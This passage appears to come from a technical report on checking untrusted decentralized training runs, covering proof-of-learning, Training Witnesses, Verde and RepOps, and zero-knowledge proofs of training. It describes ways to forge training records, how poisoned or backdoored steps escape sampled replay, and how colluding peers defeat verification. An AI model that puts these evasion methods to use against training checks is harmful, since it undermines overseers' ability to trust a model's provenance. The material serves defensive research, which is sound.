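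After 10,000 changes to two language models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, perplexity had moved by less than 0.01. The method added 1.6% to training time. Making mismatched parts work together again took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch, so stealing the parts would save an attacker some training, but at most 40% of the tokens.

The protection depends on attackers controlling few machines. For a fully protected model with 16 stages and eight copies of each, the paper's approximate formula gives an attacker with 0.1% of the machines less than a one in 10²¹ chance of collecting a matching set over 10,000 changes. If the attacker controls 5%, the formula gives a value above 1, so it no longer shows that success is unlikely.

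This protection makes it harder to check the model. Unlike in Gauntlet, a validator couldn't load the full parameters and test an update privately, though it could send test text through the pipeline. Combining the method with SENTINEL would take extra work, because each change alters what normal activations look like. The verifier would need the secret matrix to convert its running average, or would have to build a new average from trusted signals.

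### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis has trained large pipelines with public contributors, but the first public accounts exaggerated how many people took part in the latest 8-billion-parameter run. Fair Observer reported thousands of GPUs, while *Agora*, the company's technical report (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), reports 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs. The larger figure may come from an earlier 7.5-billion-parameter run, which used more than 1,700 GPUs according to *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin).

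The model has 8.6 billion parameters and trained for 40 days on about 500 billion tokens of educational web pages. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the training loss stayed close to that of a conventional run. Per unit of available computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a standard setup with Nvidia H100 GPUs. The run is strong evidence that a pipeline can work over the internet while machines join and leave.

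It is weaker evidence about trust, because Pluralis kept control of the most sensitive jobs. The model had seven stages, and contributors could join only the middle five. Only the company's machines computed the averages that kept copies of a stage in agreement. Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized". At one moment during training, the public dashboard showed Pluralis's machines supplying 92% of the computing power and contributors 8%.

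According to the report's overview, the system relies on checking each newcomer's software package before admission to protect against malicious peers. The overview doesn't mention SENTINEL. Snewin calls the code check in the earlier run a "weak form of verification" and says that stage-level checks should follow. Checking software before admission can't prove what a machine computes afterwards, since its owner may find a way to change the program.

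A contributor who got past this check could send false activations or interfere with the averaging. The company's machines averaged copies of a stage, weighting each copy by the number of samples its peer reported processing. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single attacker can force such an average to any value.

Pluralis's newest design may make SENTINEL harder to add. Pluralis's *What is Agora?* reports that in a September 2026 test with a 13-billion-parameter model, peers sent activations directly to one another instead of through centralized trainers. SENTINEL needs a trusted machine to monitor those activations, and the trainers were best placed to do it.

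## Proof-of-learning and Training Witnesses: checking a run by replaying samples of it

Replay can show that a peer carried out the training steps it declared, at least for the steps a validator chooses to check. The validator runs a recorded step again to see whether it gives the recorded result. Gauntlet and SENTINEL can't show that a peer did the declared steps, because Gauntlet tests whether an update lowers the loss and SENTINEL looks for signals that differ from the recent average. Gorbunov and colleagues used replay to check single gradients during a run. Proof-of-learning extends the idea to a saved history of the whole run, which a validator can check afterwards.

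### What the trainer saves

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed the method for two purposes. A company could use it to prove that it trained a model somebody else has copied, and the organiser of a shared run could use it to check work from untrusted computers. Whoever does the training saves:

- copies of the parameters at regular intervals, called checkpoints;
- a list of the examples in each batch;
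- hashes of those examples, so that the trainer can't invent a suitable dataset later;
- settings such as the learning rate, which is another name for the step size.

The validator first checks that the starting parameters look like fresh random numbers or come with a proof of their own. Without this rule, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim to have started from it. The validator then loads a checkpoint, repeats the next few steps on the recorded batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint:

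distance between replayed and recorded parameters ≤ tolerance

Under the definition in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a record is valid if every recorded step would pass this test.

The tolerance is necessary because repeating a calculation on a GPU rarely gives exactly the same numbers, and the differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues measured this on an image classifier for CIFAR-10. After one replayed step, the parameters differed from the originals by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. After all 78,000 steps, the difference was 96% of that distance, even with the same starting parameters and batches. A verifier therefore learns very little by replaying a whole run from the start, but can check short stretches by replaying them from saved checkpoints.

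### Replaying the largest steps

To save computation, the validator replays only some of the steps. Jia and colleagues chose the largest updates in each epoch (one pass through the training data), because a crude forgery is likely to contain a sudden jump. For example, a thief could briefly train a new model from random parameters, then switch to the stolen model and continue training it. Only one step in the resulting history would be false, so checking 200 random steps out of 78,000 would find it one time in 390. But in the group's tests, the jump was much larger than any genuine update, so a validator that checked the largest updates first would find it immediately.

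### Why forging looked as expensive as training

A more careful thief would try to reconstruct a history that leads to the stolen parameters. A training step computes the gradient at the old parameters and uses it to find the new ones. The thief has only the new parameters, so reversing the step means guessing the old ones, computing the gradient there, checking how far the resulting step lands from the new parameters, and guessing again. Each guess takes at least one gradient calculation, so reversing a step takes at least as much computation as the original step. The reversed path also has to end at parameters that look freshly random, and when the group reversed 50 steps of training, the path usually didn't.

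Jia and colleagues called this a conjecture because they had no proof. It also covers only genuine histories, in which every step follows from the one before. A forger needs only a false history that passes the validator's test.

### Two ways past the validator

Zhang and colleagues published the first such forgery in 2022. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes how the forger makes false checkpoints so similar that the differences between them fall within the tolerance, and alters the training data so that a replay will barely move the parameters. Fang and colleagues, who include all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, agreed that proof-of-learning was insecure. However, they could reproduce the attack only when checkpoints were infrequent and the tolerance was loose. The validator sets both, so it could easily block this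 version of the attack.

Their own attack doesn't depend on those settings and takes almost no computation. The forger places the false checkpoints along a straight line from random parameters to the stolen model and declares a learning rate close to zero. Suppose a parameter moves from 0 to 1 in 1,000 false steps of 0.001 each, and the tolerance is 0.01. A replay at the declared learning rate barely moves the parameter, so the result differs from the next checkpoint by about 0.001 and passes. The attack worked even when the validator replayed every step.

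A second attack exploited the validator's rule of replaying the five largest updates in each epoch. The forger made five genuine updates with a very high learning rate and faked the rest, so the validator checked only the genuine ones. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this weakness and suggested adding some random checks.

Fang and colleagues proposed a tolerance that depends on the size of the update:

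tolerance = length of the recorded or the replayed update, whichever is shorter

In the example, the replayed update is close to zero, so the tolerance is too, and the false step fails. They report that this rule stopped all attacks known at the time, but they could not prove it was the best possible rule, because the size of honest errors depends on the hardware and software. They also thought commitments, especially to the dataset, were a promising repair.

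A full proof of security would require answers to open questions about training, such as whether knowing a model's final parameters reduces the computation needed to find a genuine training path to them. The group found no practical attack of that kind. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists a proof-of-learning method that withstands attackers as an unsolved problem.

Unlike a court settling an ownership dispute, the organisers of a shared run can set the learning rate and reject any record that uses a different one, which blocks the straight-line attack as described. But a peer could still shift its parameters slightly in the same direction at every step, staying within the tolerance each time, like the attackers in *A Little Is Enough*.

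### A signed record of every step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replay steps while training is still going on. They built their system for research papers, so that readers could check, for example, whether a model had secretly trained on its test questions. A recording program runs beside the training program on the same machine. Each step works as follows:

1. The recording program takes a fingerprint of the parameters and of the optimizer's state, meaning the running averages that many optimizers carry from one step to the next. It also hashes the batch.
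2. The trainer carries out the step, and the program fingerprints the result.
3. The program hashes these entries together with secret material to produce a random number, which decides whether to replay the step. In the main tests, it replayed 1% of steps.
4. For a replay, the program restores the earlier state and repeats the step with the training code that the trainer declared at the start. It compares the parameter fingerprints, the complete optimizer states and one randomly chosen parameter.
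5. The program signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, and replaces its signing key.

Steps are selected for replay only after the program has recorded their results, so the trainer can't fake just the ones that will escape replay. If the trainer edits an old record, its hash no longer matches the one in the next record. The replay runs on the same machine moments later, so it doesn't need the loose tolerance that Fang and colleagues exploited. A trainer could also try to hide data inside the training code, so the system measures the size of the compiled code.

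### Fingerprints for parameters and data

Proof-of-learning needs full checkpoints. One checkpoint of Covenant-72B would take about 145 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, compared with about 2 gigabytes for a peer's compressed update. Liu and Sharma save space by multiplying each block of parameters by a fixed, narrow matrix and hashing the result.

The simplest version would take three parameters and record only their sum. Changing one parameter changes the sum, so anyone who wants to hide a change has to alter at least two parameters in a way that cancels out. The real system records several weighted sums for each row of a block, with different random weights in each sum, and this gives the rule

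parameters that a hidden change must alter in a row ≥ number of sums + 1

With ten sums for a row of 1,000 parameters, a change must alter at least 11 of the parameters to go undetected. Anyone who downloads the finished model can compute the same sums and check that the fingerprint appears in the record.

Liu and Sharma also tried to evade the fingerprint. Knowing the weights used in the sums, they adjusted a finished 100-million-parameter model to change its behaviour while trying to keep the sums the same. The fingerprint still detected every altered model they reported.

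For the data, the program stores a hash of each whole batch and a short value for every run of L consecutive tokens. Suppose L is 3 and the tokens have the numbers 2, 7, 5 and 1. A simplified version gives 275 for the first three tokens and 751 for the last three. The program can quickly compute the second value from the first by dropping the 2, multiplying by 10 and adding 1. The real version also divides by a large prime and keeps the remainder, so the values stay short.

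A validator can check whether a model trained on a particular passage by computing the passage's values and looking for them in the record. If the values are there, the model almost certainly trained on the passage. If they are missing and the record is accurate, the model did not train on that exact wording.

### Tests on two GPUs

Liu and Sharma tested language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the largest model on two GPUs, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, a 100-hour run would take up to 119 hours, and replaying 1% of the steps should account for only about one of the extra hours. For the smallest model, most of the extra time went on copying the optimizer's state off the GPU and writing the record.

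Many research groups could afford that. But these were short measurements on machines in one place, and Covenant-72B was trained over the internet and is 36 times the size of the largest model tested.

The system was almost certain to detect attackers who added, removed or replaced as much text as Souly and colleagues and others had found was enough to poison a model. However, Liu and Sharma spread the altered text evenly through training, so it affected many steps, while a real attacker could put it all in a few.

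### How many bad steps escape

If replaying a bad step always exposes it, the chance of missing every bad step is (1 − share of steps replayed)^(number of bad steps), by the earlier formula for spot checks.

| Bad steps | All escape if 1% of steps are replayed | All escape if 10% are replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Practically never |

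The length of the run makes no difference, because two bad steps are as likely to escape among a thousand as among a million.

The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues totaled 420,000 tokens. If each document were in a different training step, replaying 1% of steps would miss all of them about 8% of the time. But two of Covenant-72B's batches, at about 393,000 tokens each, could hold all the documents, and replay would miss both batches 98% of the time. Packing the documents together might weaken the backdoor, but the published detection rates don't cover that case.

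Liu and Sharma argue that a cheat would need about 100 complete training runs to get one false record accepted. The formula above gives that number when about 460 steps are bad, but with a single bad step, the first attempt succeeds 99% of the time. Catching a single bad step 95% of the time would require replaying 95% of the run, which nearly doubles the computation.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the table. Liu and Sharma prove soundness, which means that a validator will accept a false claim only with a stated probability, but that probability can be large. Training on undeclared data would normally change the optimizer's state, which the replay compares in full, so the table applies. An attacker that altered only the parameters might manage to make the changes cancel out in the fingerprint. The replay would then have to pick an altered parameter for its one direct comparison:

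chance that one bad step escapes ≤ 1 − share of steps replayed × share of parameters altered

If the program replays 1% of steps and the attacker alters 10% of the parameters, this limit is 99.9%. Attempts to beat the fingerprint have failed, which suggests that such changes are hard to find but doesn't rule them out.

Replaying the largest updates as well as random ones would catch some attacks that random replay alone is likely to miss. If an attacker swapped in a different model in a single step, that step would always be replayed. An attacker who spread the change over 500 small steps would have only a 0.7% chance of avoiding replay altogether. A single poisoned step of ordinary size would probably still go undetected.

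### Trusting the recording program

The recording program runs on the trainer's own machine, and a trainer who extracted its signing key could forge any record. Liu and Sharma base their proofs on a version that uses cryptography to show that the program ran correctly. For speed, the practical version instead uses an obfuscated program, whose code and keys are scrambled to make them hard to read or change. They assume that a trainer can't copy, alter or imitate this program.

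They asked an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 to produce a convincing false record, and it failed after eight hours of work. They did not carry out a full professional security audit, and this test is weak evidence about what a skilled team could do in several months, especially if peers were earning money from the run.

### Which data, and whether it was any good

An honest record shows which data a peer used, but not whether that data was accurate or varied. The mislabelled, all-sunny road photographs from the earlier example would pass every replay. Covenant-72B lacked such a record because its peers made no commitment to their data.

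Searching the hashes helps only with passages that somebody already suspects, and a paraphrase or translation won't match. Liu and Sharma run a public website that compares a record's hashes with known collections of text and shows what percentage match each one. This gives a rough idea of the sources, but a validator can't use hashes to count the photographs of snow.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that government inspectors use training records to enforce rules on large runs. One possible rule would concern code for cyberattacks in a language model's training text. Replay could confirm that the company used the text it declared, but someone would still have to check that text for such code.

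Replay, like the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, doesn't penalise honest peers for unusual data, but in proof-of-learning the validator needs to see the data for every stretch it replays. By Jia and colleagues' formula, a validator that replays one 12-step stretch in each of 200 epochs of 390 steps will see about 99.8% of the dataset. In Training Witnesses, the replay happens on the trainer's machine, so a hospital could take part without sending its records to the validator. But the validator then couldn't judge whether those records were accurate or covered rare diseases.

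## Verde: settling a dispute by recomputing one operation

Replaying 1% of a run's steps misses a single poisoned step 99 times out of 100. Having a second peer repeat the whole run would expose it, because the two peers would finish with different parameters. But someone must then determine which peer is right, and the organiser relies on peers because it can't do the whole run itself.

Refereed delegation avoids this problem. Several peers do the same job and commit to their results. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power finds a step where the peers' calculations diverge and recomputes only that step. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published the method in 2013 for ordinary computer programs. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to neural networks for the company Gensyn.

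Verde needs only one of the assigned peers to be honest, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be. One honest peer is enough because it can win a dispute against any number of dishonest peers. With more than two peers, the referee settles the disputes pair by pair.

### Finding the disputed operation

Suppose two peers each run 10,000 training steps from the same starting parameters, and the hashes of their final states differ. The referee asks both for the hash of their state after step 5,000. If those hashes match, the peers parted somewhere in the second half, and if not, in the first half. The referee then halves the remaining interval in the same way:

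10,000 → 5,000 → 2,500 → … → 1

This takes 14 rounds, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and 2¹³ is only 8,192. The last round leaves a single step that the peers began in the same state but finished in different states.

A training step is itself a long series of operations, such as matrix multiplications. If there are a million of them, finding the disputed one takes another 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The referee then repeats only that operation, out of the ten billion in the run.

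Verde uses fewer rounds than this, because the peers send many hashes at a time. With 20 per round, four rounds are enough to narrow 10,000 steps to one. The peers don't hash every step during training. Hashing the state of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds, which would add up to 42 hours over 10,000 steps. They save 20 checkpoints instead, and if there is a dispute, they repeat the disputed stretch and save 20 more within it. The extra work comes to

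1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + … ≈ 5.3% of the run

Saving 100 checkpoints at a time cuts this to about 1%, but the storage rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

For each operation in the disputed step, a peer's record contains the type of operation and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A Merkle tree ties these records to the hash that the peer has already given for the whole step, so it can't change its account at this stage. The referee looks at how the two records differ:

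- If the peers performed different operations, the referee checks which one the declared model calls for.
- If they used different inputs, the referee traces the input back to the training data, the starting checkpoint or an earlier operation on which the peers agreed. A peer that had slipped in a poisoned batch would lose here, because its hash wouldn't match the declared data.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee runs the operation.

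Only the last case requires the referee to do any training work. Arun and colleagues estimate that this work takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and the referee can split a large operation into smaller ones if necessary.

### Why honest peers can disagree

A hash changes completely if one bit changes, so the search works only if honest peers get exactly the same numbers. On different GPUs they usually don't. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

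(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors that work at the same time, then combines their results. GPUs with different numbers of processors split the sum differently, so two honest peers with different GPUs could disagree within the first step, and the referee's machine might match neither.

These differences start small but can grow enough to change a model's accuracy. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the batch size and the number and generation of GPUs.

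### RepOps: the same order on every GPU

Gensyn's solution is RepOps (reproducible operators), a software library that fixes the order of the additions. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum. With RepOps, a GPU can compute many entries at once, but it always adds the terms of each entry in the same order. This leaves some of the GPU's processors idle, especially when the matrices are small.

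The table shows how much longer RepOps took than PyTorch, the usual software, running Nvidia's standard routines. Inference means running a finished model. The T4 is an older GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the A100 is a larger data-centre GPU.

| Model | Task | Extra time on T4 | Extra time on A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Training | 258% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Training | 374% | 67% |
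| Llama, 1 billion | Inference | 218% | 58% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Fine-tuning | Not tested | 126% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Inference | Not tested | 98% |

Training the 1-billion-parameter Llama on an A100 took 1.67 times as long as usual, so two peers would together use about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run. On T4s, they would use about 9.5 times as much. For large matrix multiplications alone, Arun and colleagues say in their introduction that the slowdown is below 30%, but they measured about 35% on one GPU and 60% to 70% on another.

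A bigger obstacle is that the version of RepOps Arun and colleagues tested handles only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per peer. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers to save memory, and each Covenant-72B peer had at least eight GPUs. Dividing a model among several GPUs creates more sums whose order has to be fixed, and they leave that for future work.

### Recording rounding decisions instead

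Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, let each GPU add in its own order and remove the resulting differences afterwards. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. The GPUs' results differ only in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding usually makes them identical. This fails when a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers. If the GPUs were rounding to whole numbers, for example, one might get 2.4999 and round to 2, while another might get 2.5001 and round to 3.

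The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and an auditor that repeats the run copies those decisions. The auditor mustn't copy the direction for values far from the halfway point. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, an auditor that gets 2.9999 and also rounds down will get 2.

With this method, full training runs matched exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU. The group trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. (Arun and colleagues give the GPT-2 model's size as 1.5 billion parameters, which makes the method look more efficient than it is.) The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as it would have without rounding and recording, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

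The records take about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50, which adds up to roughly 7.5 terabytes over the 100 epochs of the ResNet-50 run. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, so nearly all of this data is unnecessary, but the trainer can't tell in advance which values will need correcting.

A dishonest trainer could also exploit the records, because the auditor accepts either rounding direction near the halfway point and the trainer can pick whichever suits it. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer still couldn't plant whatever backdoor it liked, since it must use the declared data and settings. They also found that changing the GPU altered the final parameters less than a hundredth as much as changing the order of the training data. This is only partly reassuring, because they measured accidental rounding differences. Deliberate ones could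 all push the same way, like the small shifts in *A Little Is Enough*, and the group leaves that question open.

### How common identical results already are

AI developers increasingly want identical results for other reasons, such as tracking down bugs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training and inference software that produces bit-for-bit identical results every time. Results in training usually vary because of atomic addition, in which processors add their numbers to a shared total in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek's engineers gave each processor its own total and then added the totals in a fixed order. The company reports very little slowdown. However, DeepSeek controls all its own machines, which makes the problem much easier than it is for strangers using different graphics cards.

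Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) and argues that ordinary inference is already deterministic. Cankaya ran unmodified software and got identical bits whenever the GPU model, the software versions, the batch size and the division of the model among GPUs stayed the same, except with some compressed models whose software used atomic addition. A major software update changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

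Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU, bit for bit. A referee could use something similar to repeat an operation exactly as a particular card would. But two honest peers with different cards would still get different hashes, so they would need matching cards or a library like RepOps. Cankaya's tests covered only inference, and he notes that training can introduce atomic additions in several places.

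Even on a single GPU, inference results can vary with the number of simultaneous requests, because the software changes the order of its additions. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab published routines that keep the order fixed, and got identical output in 1,000 runs of one model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the first version's loss of speed at about 61.5%, while Yang and colleagues give about 20% for matrix multiplication alone. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that fixing the order for every request is unnecessarily strict, since only some users need repeatable answers.

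The slowdown is likely to shrink. Yang and colleagues made GPUs add numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, which fixes the order but still allows many additions at once. Of 27 routines they tested, 19 came within 10% of normal speed, and some were faster. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) divides each long sum based only on its length, so different types of GPU divide it the same way. Verde needs this consistency across GPU types, but the 2026 method is for inference, and Yang and colleagues tested single routines rather than whole training runs.

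Gensyn's own products also run finished models. *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that Gensyn uses Verde and RepOps in Judge, a product for AI evaluations that outsiders can check. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, describes a package that runs more than 40 open models with RepOps and issues a receipt with each answer. Anyone who doubts an answer can rerun the job on their own hardware and compare the results. These products show that RepOps is usable outside the laboratory, but they don't test Verde on a large training run.

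### Deposits and penalties

To avoid the expense of running every job twice, the organiser can use optimistic verification, which means accepting a result unless somebody challenges it within a set time. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for inference. The provider of the computing power puts up a deposit and publishes a commitment to its answer. If a challenger reruns the job and disagrees, the two go through a search much like Verde's, and a provider that loses pays a financial penalty. TAO allows for small rounding differences, so it can use ordinary GPU software, and it slowed honest work by only 0.3%. However, a committee vote decides some disputes, which requires most of the committee to be honest.

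Someone also has to check the work. If cheating is rare, a challenger will spend a lot on electricity and almost never catch anyone, so the organiser may have to pay challengers even when they find no cheating.

Gensyn suggests a cheaper arrangement for training, in which one peer does the whole run and a second repeats a randomly chosen stretch of it. As with any random replay, a single bad step will usually escape, so the penalty has to make up for the low chance of detection. Cheating doesn't pay if

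penalty > gain from cheating × chance of escaping ÷ chance of getting caught

A peer that fakes one stretch in 100 has a 1% chance of getting caught, so the penalty must exceed 99 times its gain to deter it. If cheating saves $5 of electricity, a deposit of $500 is enough. If a backdoor is worth $1 million to the attacker, the deposit would have to be more than $99 million, which few honest volunteers could afford. Penalties are therefore a sensible way to deter lazy peers but a weak defence against sabotage.

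### Collusion and harmful jobs

Having two or more peers repeat the whole job catches a single bad step without relying on large deposits, provided that one of them is honest. If all of them cheat in the same way, their hashes match and the referee never looks. When the organiser assigns peers at random from a large pool, the chance of this is about

(attacker's share of the peers)^(peers per job)

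An attacker with 10% of the peers would control every peer on about 1% of jobs if each job had two peers, or 0.1% if each had three. In a run of 1,000 separately assigned jobs, even three peers per job would leave a 63% chance that the attacker controls every peer on at least one job. An attacker who supplied 90% of the peers through a Sybil attack would control 81% of two-peer jobs. Arun and colleagues add that honest peers can also fail together, for instance if they all rent machines in the same data centre.

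A lazy peer might also wait for the other peer's hash and submit the same one. The organiser can prevent this by having each peer include a secret random number in its commitment and reveal it only after both have committed.

Like other kinds of replay, Verde doesn't penalise honest peers for unusual data, but the referee and every peer on the job need access to that data.

The referee also doesn't check whether the declared job is sound. Two honest peers that train on the mislabelled, all-sunny road photographs will produce the same bad model, and their hashes will match. Gensyn compares its guarantee to the signature on a cheque, which confirms who signed it but not that the bank will pay. Checking the data is a separate expense, and duplication leaves less money for it. When training costs 3.3 times as much as usual, a fixed budget buys less than a third as much of it, so an organiser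 may have to choose between checking the work and adding the photographs of snow.

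## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training is a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed a declared procedure, and it doesn't reveal the data or the parameters. A hospital could use one to show that it trained correctly on its patients' records without letting anyone else read them. Such a proof takes far more computation than replay. But no validator has to see the training data and nobody has to trust a program on the trainer's machine, whereas replay requires one or the other.

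The trainer publishes commitments to the starting parameters and the dataset, and later to the final parameters. The proof then shows that

committed starting parameters + committed data + declared update rule → committed final parameters

A full proof covers every operation in every step, so a trainer that altered one step would have a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. Replaying a sample of the steps would probably miss the change. However, for large models, producing the proof takes thousands of times as long as the training it covers.

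### Proving one training step

Proof systems need exact arithmetic, so most of them replace decimals with integers. With a scale of 100, 0.25 becomes 25 and 0.5 becomes 50. Their product is 1,250, which the trainer divides by 100 to return to the original scale, then rounds from 12.5 to 13. The integers also wrap around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock.

The order of additions never changes the result in this arithmetic, which avoids the problem that led Gensyn to write RepOps. But the proof then covers an integer version of the training, which differs slightly from what a GPU normally computes.

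Most of the work in a training step is multiplying matrices. A verifier can check a product without repeating it by using Freivalds' test, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose the trainer claims that A × B = C, where semicolons separate the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

The verifier picks a random vector r, here (2, 3), and computes:

1. B × r = (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38)
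2. A × (B × r) = (1×28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236)
3. C × r = (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 51×3) = (104, 239)

The last two results differ, so C is wrong (the 51 should be 50). For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, a full multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, and the test takes about 50 million.

A wrong C passes the test only if its errors cancel for the chosen r. The chance of this is at most 1 divided by the prime, whether one entry is false or a million are. For a 31-bit prime, that is about one in two billion. However, the trainer must commit to C before the verifier chooses r. A trainer who knew that r was (2, 3) could replace the correct second row, 43 and 50, with 46 and 48, and the result would still be 236.

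Freivalds' test requires the verifier to have the matrices. Zero-knowledge systems often use a related method called sumcheck instead, which turns each committed matrix into a polynomial and checks the product at a random point. Each round of questions halves the number of terms in the sum, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. At the end, the trainer proves that one value from each polynomial matches its commitment, and the system masks these values to keep the matrices secret.

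Neural networks also contain functions that additions and multiplications can't express directly. One of the most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, split each input into its size and a sign, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones:

input = size × (2 × sign − 1)

output = size × sign

gradient passed back = incoming gradient × sign

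For an input of −7, the size is 7 and the sign is 0, so the output and gradient are both zero. These equations use only arithmetic, so a proof can cover them. For more complicated functions, a system can publish a table of every valid input-output pair, then prove that each pair the trainer used is in the table.

To join the steps into one proof, the system has to show that each step starts from the parameters the previous one ended with. zkDL stacks matrix products of the same shape from different layers and steps and proves them together. Stacking 1,024 products adds only about ten rounds. Another approach is to have each new proof include a check of the earlier ones, so that the last proof covers the whole run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a final proof of this kind is 4 to 6 megabytes and that anyone can check it in less than 0.2 seconds.

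### Measured costs

zkDL produced a proof in under a second per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters, using a GPU and batches of 64 small photographs. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, needed about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier called VGG-11, according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*. This doesn't make zkDL 900 times faster, because the networks and proof systems differ. Kaizen's purpose, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, was to combine proofs more efficiently across many steps.

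Later systems prove fine-tuning of much larger language models, but only when the fine-tuning uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. In the November 2026 review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang ran one such system, VeriLoRA, on an A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Input length | Time to prove one step | Time to check the proof | Proving time ÷ ordinary step |
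|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 64 tokens | 38 s | 12 s | 5,000 |
| 7 billion | 512 tokens | 76 s | 18 s | 9,000 |
| 7 billion | 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 40 s | 11,100 |
| 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 47 s | Not measured |

VeriLoRA puts the slowdown at only about 1,000 times. Its proving times, 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, are fairly close to the review's, so the two estimates probably differ mainly in how long an ordinary training step takes.

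Either slowdown is too high for a run like Covenant-72B, where peers trained for 20 minutes per round. At a 1,000-fold slowdown, a peer would need two weeks to prove one round, and at 11,100-fold it would need five months. These are rough extrapolations from LoRA, and proving an update to all 72 billion parameters could take longer.

Akgül and colleagues report a faster time of 17 to 31 seconds per step, but the figure is hard to interpret because they don't give the model's size. Their integer approximations also raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%.

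Intermediate results take up much of the time and memory needed for a proof, because the trainer has to account for every activation and gradient. For one VeriLoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, they add up to about 2.9 terabytes, so the system has to handle one layer at a time to fit on one GPU. Proving that the fixed weights match their commitment took about 11.5 seconds at every input length Xia and colleagues tried, but doing the same for intermediate results took 6 seconds at 64 tokens and 55 seconds at 2,048.

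Faster hardware helps less than its headline figures suggest. Xia and colleagues describe a GPU program that made sumcheck eight times as fast but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, because other parts then took up most of the time. Only three of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed had been tried on a neural network.

Software mistakes can also undermine the guarantee. Xia and colleagues found that a public release of zkLLM, a system for proving a finished model's answers, still accepted proofs after the researchers changed the model's weights, because the code never tied the weights to the claim. Even if the mathematics is sound, a validator needs to know that the program implements it correctly.

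### The case that frontier training is provable

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue that a different design for these proofs could keep the extra cost to the trainer to between 2% and 10%. They accept two earlier assessments that existing systems are impractical for the largest models. Shavit wrote in 2023 that the proofs couldn't efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that they would increase the cost of training about 500,000 times and reveal the model's architecture.

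In this design, the company commits to its dataset, its starting parameters and a detailed description of each training step. The description stays secret, and the auditor sees only its hash. During training, the company hashes six intermediate results per layer at every step and links the hashes in a chain. The auditor's own device also hashes the traffic between machines. Without this independent record, the company could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.

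The auditor commits to a random seed before training and reveals it after the company has finished its chain of hashes. The seed selects the steps, layers and individual numbers to check. The company repeats the selected steps and proves that the selected numbers are correct, so the proof does not have to cover the whole run.

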